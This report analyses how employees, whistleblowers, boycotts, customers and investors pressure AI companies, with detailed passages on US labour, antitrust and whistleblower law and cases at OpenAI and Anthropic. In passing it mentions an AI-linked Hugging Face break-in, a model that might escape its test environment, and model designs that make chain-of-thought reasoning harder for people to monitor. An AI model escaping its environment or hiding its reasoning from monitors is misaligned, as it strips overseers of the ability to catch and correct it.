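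Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared speaking would hurt their careers. Google says it has channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Both may be true, since an employee can have somewhere to complain and still expect to suffer for it. Her experience also shows the main weakness of resigning. The union lost an organiser, while Google could hire another engineer to work on power grids.

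In November 2026, hundreds of Google employees signed a petition against the company's plan to cut off access to Google Search the following year for schools that turned off its Gemini AI tools. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents more than 1,000 workers, organised the petition. Reversing the policy would presumably cost Google far less than halting a training run, but the company's leaders had only acknowledged the petition, without answering any specific demand, when Mother Jones reported on it later that month. By then, America's three largest school districts were discussing other search engines, which may have worried the company more than the petition did.

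### What US labour law protects

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that worried AI employees who stay in their jobs should organise. He thinks an informal group could be enough, given the legal protection for **concerted activity**, which is joint action by employees over their working conditions. The group could oppose unfair dismissals, such as those of three safety researchers at OpenAI in October, and hold the company to its promises. Alexander thinks executives who mean to keep a promise should welcome this, because outsiders are more likely to believe a company whose staff would expose any cheating.

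American employees don't need a recognised union to have a legal right to act together. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects joint action for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore employer could not lawfully dismiss seven non-union machinists for walking out because their workshop was too cold.

But Alexander doesn't mention that the Act leaves out supervisors, who can direct or discipline other employees using their own judgement. A 1974 Supreme Court decision also excludes managers who help make company policy. Many ordinary researchers would qualify for protection, but a research lead might not, and a chief scientist almost certainly would not. So companies may find it easiest to lawfully dismiss the people whose absence would hurt a project most.

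The group's demand must also concern its members' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to distribute a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state law on unions. Political subjects can therefore count, but the court added that the connection to employees' interests can become too weak. Applied to AI, the test probably works out roughly as follows:

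| Demand | Connection to working conditions | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation against staff who report dangers | Direct | Likely |
| Limits on automating researchers' jobs | Direct | Likely |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on whether they would protect staff or affect their work | Uncertain |
| A halt to a training run because it endangers the public | Weak | Unlikely |

Alexander suggests starting with recursive self-improvement because it threatens researchers' jobs as well as everyone's safety. This is good legal advice, and it might attract colleagues who do not worry about extinction. However, a company could settle such a dispute by guaranteeing the researchers' jobs and then continue the research. Staff who want a halt would have to keep pressing their safety demand after getting a good offer on jobs.

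Employees with a protected purpose can still lose legal protection because of their methods. Those who refuse one task while drawing full pay for others are usually holding a partial strike, which the law does not protect. This is a problem for the researchers in Alexander's main example, who refuse to build a type of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They would be safer legally if they stopped all work and tied the strike to a working condition. Occupying the premises is also risky. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of workers who had seized their employer's factory buildings, though a brief, peaceful work stoppage on the premises can be lawful.

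A company may permanently replace people who strike over ordinary working conditions. Strikers who offer to return keep a right to suitable vacancies as they arise, so Alexander isn't quite right that the company can dismiss them because their jobs have been filled. If the company's own unlawful conduct caused the strike, it must take them back as soon as they offer to return. People who strike over a purely political matter may have no protection.

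Enforcement is also slow. The dismissed Nimbus protesters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, at the end of April 2024. Two and a half years later, nobody had publicly reported an outcome. Even if AI researchers win such a case, back pay and their old jobs may be worth little to them if their work has been automated in the meantime.

Alexander replies that top researchers hardly need the law, because their company can't risk losing dozens of them at once. This is probably true of a few dozen people at each company, but it is much less reassuring for a junior engineer or any group too small to stop a project.

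Formal union recognition would give staff only limited extra influence. A company must bargain with a union that represents most of the relevant employees, but only over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, although it must discuss the effects on staff. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably refuse to bargain over whether to train a model, but would have to discuss the jobs the model replaced.

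### Agreements between staff at rival companies

Alexander proposes that staff groups at different companies make a deal. Suppose OpenAI's leaders say they must build the model that is harder to monitor because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build it. If both groups promised to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. This is the assurance problem from the two-company example, except that employees would make the promises. They might also notice a secret project before any outside inspector did.

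A similar deal between the companies themselves could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", lists antitrust among the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown. A company has more freedom to act alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead.

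Employees have an exemption from antitrust law that companies lack. Under a 1941 Supreme Court decision, it covers a union that acts in its members' own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups, such as employers. In 1945 the court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. In 1965 the court added that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with some employers to impose terms on their competitors.

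Alexander is right that a deal between staff groups would face less antitrust scrutiny, but the exemption depends on executives staying out of it. If Altman and Amodei encouraged the deal or passed messages through their employees, a court could treat it as an agreement between the companies. The deal would also need a plausible connection to the researchers' interests as employees, for the same reason a strike does.

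Alexander underestimates the legal risk in his example. He accepts that it may be on the border of legality, but expects any penalty to be weak and to come too late to matter. Yet anyone who proves that an unlawful agreement harmed their business can claim three times their losses, and serious antitrust offences can carry prison sentences. Prosecutors might well leave a group of worried researchers alone, but the researchers would personally bear the risk of prosecution.

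OpenAI's staff would probably have to describe a new type of model to ask Anthropic's staff about it, and labour law does not give them a general right to share trade secrets with a competitor. It would be safer for each group to announce publicly which kinds of work it would refuse, without revealing what its company was building.

Asking the government for help is safer still. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors can jointly petition the government without breaking antitrust law, even if the rule they want would restrict competition. "Pacing the Frontier" is a petition to the government, so the companies could endorse it with little legal risk.

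Alexander also admits that a deal between OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers would not stop Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek from building the same model. He hopes it would at least give other companies a standard to adopt and governments a starting point for a treaty. Employees at the two companies would still bear most of the risk, and their employers would have a strong argument for breaking the deal as soon as an outsider got ahead.

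## Resignations, whistleblowing and public breaks by senior staff

Researchers who can't persuade their colleagues to join them in refusing work can still act alone, by resigning or by telling outsiders what they know. This becomes elite defection when the company's leaders depend on the person who does it. Defection can also mean a chief scientist contradicting the chief executive in public, a director voting to dismiss him, or a research lead taking a team to a rival. In November 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist, who was also a director, voted to remove Sam Altman, but within four days he signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

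The company can usually replace a defector's work, but it may suffer more from what the defector reveals, or from the effect on colleagues who trusted that person's judgement.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving and object for longer. Managers listen more carefully to critics who could plausibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, people don't bother to object, and those who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organisation loses the critics best able to improve it.

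AI researchers can easily leave their jobs because rival companies compete to hire them. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff left and founded Anthropic, a competitor, in 2021.

### Why defections come in clusters

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of why people act together. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first speaks out alone. The second then speaks because one person has, the third because two have, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

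If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because her shares vest next month, the first researcher still speaks out, but the other nine stay silent because none of them is willing to be second. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

A chief executive therefore can't conclude from silence that the staff are content, nor can campaigners conclude from a wave of resignations that one company's staff are much angrier than another's. Campaigners can also use the model to decide whom to help. In the second group, a lawyer who reassures the researcher whose threshold rose to 2 could set off all the others, while reassuring the most reluctant person would probably change nothing.

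A quiet departure can also stop others from speaking out. If the researcher with a threshold of 3 leaves the original group without giving a reason, only three people speak out, because the next person will join only after four others have. If she publicly explains why she is leaving, and her colleagues count her, everyone else follows.

People care who has spoken out as well as how many have. Resignations can also cluster because one event alarms several people at once, even if none of them influences the others. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October. Liguori left over military work, so the dates alone are poor evidence that one resignation led to the other.

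Several things raise or lower thresholds in an AI company:

- **Unvested shares.** Employees who leave early lose them. A stock market listing may keep people quiet beforehand and free them to speak once they can sell.
- **Confidentiality terms.** These make speaking riskier. They also hide earlier objectors, so employees underestimate how much company they would have.
- **Legal help.** Astral Codex Ten recommends Psst, a nonprofit that advises worried technology workers. It warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and that someone who complains internally and then leaks the same complaint is easy to identify.
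- **The company of others.** Organisers can hold back a letter until an agreed number of people have signed it, so that nobody has to go first. They can also accept anonymous signatures.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left on friendly terms, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

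Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later that month the board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. The departures may have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI was also about to train a new flagship model and had other reasons to show that somebody was overseeing it. Leike joined Anthropic and continued similar research there.

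Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left in April. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his shares at nearly $2m.

The news site Vox reported the terms in May. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

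This was a real concession, but an easy one for OpenAI to make. Giving up the clause did not slow any research, and OpenAI gained little from a threat it said it had never carried out. It also needed to keep recruiting people who could now read about the threat.

The following month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

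1. Companies would not forbid criticism over risks, or take away money people had earned as punishment for it.
2. Staff could report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Current and former staff could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

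OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was important and said it already had an anonymous hotline. It did not adopt the fourth principle, which was the hardest to accept because it would have let employees decide when the company's own channels had failed.

The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Two years later, about 350 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", many of them openly. Employees may have become more willing to speak out, but the later statement was also much safer to sign, because it asked only the government to act and OpenAI endorsed it.

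In July 2024 whistleblowers went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They complained that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and seek the company's consent before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected lawful disclosures.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but believed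 they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would be careful.

He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

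Coxon's main factual claim was that senior people at AI companies are more frightened in private than they admit to the press. He didn't expose a particular act of wrongdoing, as a whistleblower usually does. Outsiders could not easily check his claim, but his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed part of it. Hubinger replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

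Hubinger's reply arguably strengthened Coxon's case more than the resignation did, because Hubinger ran the relevant research and had no grievance. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) focuses on the agreement between the two men.

Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, and International Business Times found no detailed rebuttal from either. Anthropic's alignment lead agreed with much of what Coxon had said, which would have made it hard for the company to write one.

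Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Dario Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier" on 12 September, and Altman agreed with it. Amodei's call came four days after the resignation, but also less than three weeks after the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed Coxon shortly before he quit. Anthropic did not promise to stop the work Coxon objected to.

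A safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger. Coxon drew far more attention with a similar warning, perhaps because he had helped build the models and chose a moment when people were already worried about them.

He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares were due to vest in another two. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at Stanford University on 9 November, explaining, "I like money, bro." After several days of ridicule he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The shares were a poor reason to doubt him, because his warnings could only reduce their value. But audiences seem to expect defectors to give up everything, which is a lot to ask of people who might speak out in future.

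On the day of Anthropic's listing, he was outside its headquarters, saying it should refuse to work on recursive self-improvement. He thought there was too little time left for safety research to help and that only political action would slow the companies down.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three had been pressing the company on safety. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

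Balesni was campaigning to preserve the **chain of thought**, the written reasoning a model produces while it works on a problem. Researchers read it to catch misbehaving models, and OpenAI's staff had used it to investigate the break-in. Newer designs could let models reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't read.

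On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to disappear in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom OpenAI suspected of leaking. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2pm and dismissed them.

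They had each heard a different reason:

| Researcher | What the researcher reports OpenAI saying | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | He had communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| **Balesni** | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| **Wang** | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

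The three published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source or mishandling sensitive information, and said that Balesni had kept board members and executives informed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted written rules for such discussions, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as the blogger Zvi quotes them.

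OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026) reprints the statement, which gives no details of the breach. OpenAI also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

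OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss an employee who is also a critic, and it may have legal reasons to keep that reason private. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls them a basic security precaution, but they may have been the best evidence of what he and Balesni told Greenblatt.

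Astral Codex Ten concludes that the accusations "seem to be false". The shifting explanations and OpenAI's record make this a reasonable guess, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

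OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but it had already made similar promises. It later disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research had worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, the people embedded evaluators will most need to question have become less willing to speak, and OpenAI's policy of welcoming evaluators will achieve less.

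### What whistleblower law protects

In most places a company may dismiss an employee for revealing its secrets unless a specific law forbids the dismissal. Many of these laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but the most serious danger from an AI system may not be illegal until somebody gets hurt.

| Law, as of late 2026 | Who it protects | Reports of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
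| **California's AI safety law, SB 53** | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected if the danger could be catastrophic |
| **California's general whistleblower law** | Employees in any industry | Mostly unprotected |
| **US federal securities laws** | Mainly staff of listed companies, and people who report to the SEC | Protected only if the report concerns misleading investors or a similar offence |
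| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | Employees, contractors and former staff | Protected only if the danger may also breach EU rules, such as the AI Act |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects reports to managers with the power to act, California's attorney general and federal authorities, but not posts on social media. The danger reported must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage, from a single incident. Employees can also report breaches of the act. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not have qualified, because assessing risks wasn't his job.

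Under the act, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden of proof could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni's warnings to their managers might qualify as protected reports if the two employees reasonably feared a catastrophe. Their conversations with Greenblatt probably wouldn't, because the act does not list outside researchers among the people an employee may tell.

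Federal protection has more gaps. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had warned the government before July that a model might escape its test environment. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by government employees. Another federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law.

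Anthropic's employees gained some protection when the company listed its shares, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report that investors have been misled. The Act could protect an employee who reported that Anthropic was hiding failed safety tests from shareholders. It would be much less useful to an employee who reported that AI might kill everyone, since Anthropic already warns of "existential risks" in its share documents.

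Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap by extending the "substantial and specific" standard to current and former staff and contractors of AI companies, and by stopping companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

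In the EU, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The gap is smaller there because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a danger may already be breaking the law. But these duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and may not cover an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. An employee in San Francisco would also struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

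The directive can protect people who go public, but they must normally report to the authorities first and wait for a response, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. This rule sensibly gives regulators a chance to act, but it is awkward for whistleblowers, because a company will first suspect an employee who has used the proper channels when the story reaches a newspaper.

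British law gives Google DeepMind's London staff a broader right. It protects workers who report something they reasonably believe endangers someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They still have to report it to the right recipient, and the tests for going to the press are much stricter.

### Whether to quit or stay

A resignation is more convincing to a stranger than a complaint because the person resigning gives up a job. Suppose 30% of a company's researchers think its work is seriously dangerous. If 60% of them say so publicly, and 30% of the others make the same complaint for attention or out of irritation with their managers, about 46% of the people complaining are sincere. Now suppose 20% of the worried researchers resign over the danger, and only 2% of the others resign and give that reason. About 81% of the people who resign citing the danger are then sincere.

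These numbers are invented, and they concern only whether someone is sincere. A sincere person who gives up a fortune can still be mistaken. How much people give up also varies widely, since a researcher who moves to an equally well-paid job at a rival gives up much less than one who leaves the industry.

Resigning can also set back the cause. The project described earlier has 40 specialists and stops if 30 of them refuse to work on it. If 32 object, they can stop it. Suppose five of the objectors resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who don't mind. The five may have persuaded the public, but only 27 objectors remain, which is too few to stop the project by striking.

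Staff who leave also lose access to information. Coxon can describe what his colleagues believed in September 2026, but he can't see what Anthropic is training now. Korbak, who was dismissed rather than resigning, could no longer help METR navigate OpenAI's records.

But staying can become an excuse. Hirschman discussed the officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Lyndon Johnson's government. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Once everyone expected the objection, they could listen politely and carry on. An AI company may value its internal critics in the same way, as proof to recruits and regulators that it takes safety seriously. Critics who have objected for a year and can't name a decision they changed have reason to suspect that this is their role.

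The case for leaving is stronger for people who make models more capable, since leaving takes some labour away from the work they fear. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses someone who was trying to make that work less dangerous. Staying makes sense for a safety researcher who still has influence, but not for one whose warnings have no effect.

Employees can also threaten to resign before doing so. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone about to quit should consider asking for a specific change first. A threat works best when several people make it together and the company can meet the demand by a fixed date. If the company refuses, they have to leave, or it won't believe the next threat. They should also get legal advice before making the threat, because once the company knows they may leave, it may cut off their access to the evidence they would need.

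## Pressure through customers, investors, courts and data-centre sites

When protests and dissent from researchers don't persuade an AI company's leaders, campaigners can turn to outsiders instead. The company still needs customers to pay, investors to buy shares and local councils to approve new data centres, and it has to obey the courts.

The extra step gives a campaign another chance to fail, because the outsider has to act and the action has to hurt the company in a way that a halt would relieve. OpenAI loses the same $20 a month whether a subscriber leaves ChatGPT over safety or because its answers are dull, and it may find it easier to win both subscribers back with a better model.

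### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel and stop using ChatGPT, began in late January 2026. A few dozen left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started it, some of them experienced climate organisers. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5m to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Donald Trump. The couple's donations made up almost a quarter of what the group raised in the second half of 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. The organisers also complained that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

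OpenAI's Pentagon contract soon gave the QuitGPT boycotters another grievance. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* reports that the actor Mark Ruffalo and the singer Katy Perry supported the boycott. None of the boycotters' complaints concerned a training run or a dangerous release. QuitGPT is useful evidence of how hard consumers can press an AI company, but OpenAI could have met every complaint without halting any AI development.

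The organisers took their theory from Scott Galloway, a marketing professor. He argued that a fall in OpenAI's subscriptions might influence the president through a long chain of effects, by spreading through the stock market and threatening a downturn. Galloway's own campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, recommends QuitGPT because the most effective boycotts have been "narrow and easy". Cancelling takes a minute, but TechRadar's *QuitGPT* points out that people who rely on ChatGPT for daily work give up more than people who change their brand of soft drink.

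By 12 February, the organisers claimed that more than 17,000 people had signed up. Later that month the campaign's website claimed 700,000 pledges, a figure that Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* describes as unverified. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) still gave 700,000 in mid-June, so either sign-ups had stalled or the publication had repeated an old number. The sign-up form mixed people who had cancelled with people who only promised to stop using ChatGPT, some of whom may never have paid for it. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025, so even 700,000 departures would have been less than 0.1% of them.

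The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower independently estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled from 27 to 28 February, just after OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract. But that figure covers a single day's change, and people can delete an app without cancelling a subscription. OpenAI has not said how many paying customers it lost.

Many of those who left probably kept using AI. QuitGPT suggested switching to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Such a boycott can reward a company for setting a limit that its rival did not, as Anthropic had done with the Pentagon. It helps much less if the aim is to stop all three companies from training larger models, because the money only moves from one to another.

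### Business contracts

If all 700,000 people had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168m. A few large business customers could withdraw far more. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company took in $16.3bn in the first half of the year, and the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn. The five customers therefore spent about $8.3bn, or $1.7bn each on average.

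At that rate, one such customer is worth $2.2bn a year, about 13 times the most generous estimate of what QuitGPT cost OpenAI. Around nine million people would have to cancel a $20-a-month subscription to match the loss of that customer.

Large customers can also act quickly. Many of Anthropic's have no long-term contract and can stop spending "at any time and for any reason". A purchasing manager can often move work to a rival's model within weeks. Before renewing a contract, a customer can ask for specific terms, such as prompt reports of security incidents or access for embedded evaluators. It can check whether the developer has met them, but it cannot see what else the developer is training.

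Businesses usually want better models sooner, which works against campaigners. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of its recent models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A developer that halted training alone would probably lose these customers faster than it would through any boycott.

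The most powerful customers may press for fewer precautions. After Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on military use, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal court ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had planned to charge. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107bn, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 19 November, while protesters blocked the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, the shares rose 17% to close at $97.17.

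Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks was one item in more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026). The strong demand for shares suggests that such warnings do little to deter investors, though investors may still believe them. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by buying another company's shares instead, because those would become worthless too.

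A risk warning also protects the company that gives it, because American law lets investors sue over misleading statements. Companies therefore describe a wide range of risks. Anthropic, for example, says it tries to reduce the dangers but can give "no assurance" of success, which commits it to very little.

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned investors it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public mission, even at shareholders' expense in the short term. That warning could help a future safety halt, because investors who sued over one would have a hard time claiming that it surprised them.

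Mowshowitz is less encouraged by Anthropic's plans, which he reads as accepting embedded evaluators but not slowing down alone. He thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic has raised money for the research that some of the protesters outside its office want banned.

### What shareholders can do

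The L.A. Times columnist says shareholders could do "Nothing" if Anthropic's management failed them, and he is right about voting. KSL reports that the founders' 50.1% of the votes applies to shareholder proposals as well as to the directors they help elect. A resolution to halt a training run would therefore get only 49.9% even if every other voting shareholder backed it.

The founders keep this control until about three years after the number of them still at the company falls below three. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will be slow. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors.

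A **shareholder resolution** is a proposal that investors vote on at a company's annual meeting. Under thresholds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission set in 2020, an investor can propose one only after holding at least $25,000 of shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. People who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing would be unable to propose one until at least November 2027. Most resolutions are advisory, so directors can ignore them even if they pass.

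A shareholder resolution can embarrass a company even if it fails. In 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple supported a resolution asking it to report on how it used AI and what ethical rules it followed. Directors who depend on ordinary shareholders for re-election have reason to notice such a result, but Anthropic's directors depend on the founders and the trust.

The column overlooks shareholders' power to enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its directors must balance investors' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its mission of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf to enforce this duty if they hold at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed, shares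 worth at least $2m, whichever is less.

The listing therefore made such a lawsuit much cheaper to bring. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $30bn, while $2m, which a charitable foundation could afford, bought about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. The foundation would probably still lose, because Delaware law protects directors who have considered a decision properly and have no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person could have approved the decision. But the case might reveal board documents that campaigners would otherwise never see.

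Investors can also sell their shares. This takes no money from Anthropic, because somebody else buys them. If the sales lowered the share price, raising more money or paying staff in shares would become more expensive, but the company already had $131bn on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic may need investors again because it has promised to buy so much computing power. The L.A. Times puts its commitments at roughly $500bn and Mowshowitz at about $800bn, depending on what is counted. The company cannot cancel many of these contracts, so if its sales disappointed, lenders and new investors could set conditions for rescuing it.

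The contracts also give Anthropic a financial reason to keep training, since it has to pay for the computers whether or not it trains anything on them. That reason is weaker as long as there is enough demand for its existing models, because Anthropic can use many of the same chips to run them for customers.

A company probably pays most attention to investors just before it lists, when bad news can lower the price of its shares. Anthropic has already listed, but OpenAI has reportedly postponed its listing until 2027 (Africanews, *Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO*). QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, while OpenAI was considering going public (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

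### Insurers

By late 2025 several American insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies because they couldn't estimate the potential losses. Campaigners can encourage this caution by giving insurers evidence of accidents, although most policies are renewed only once a year.

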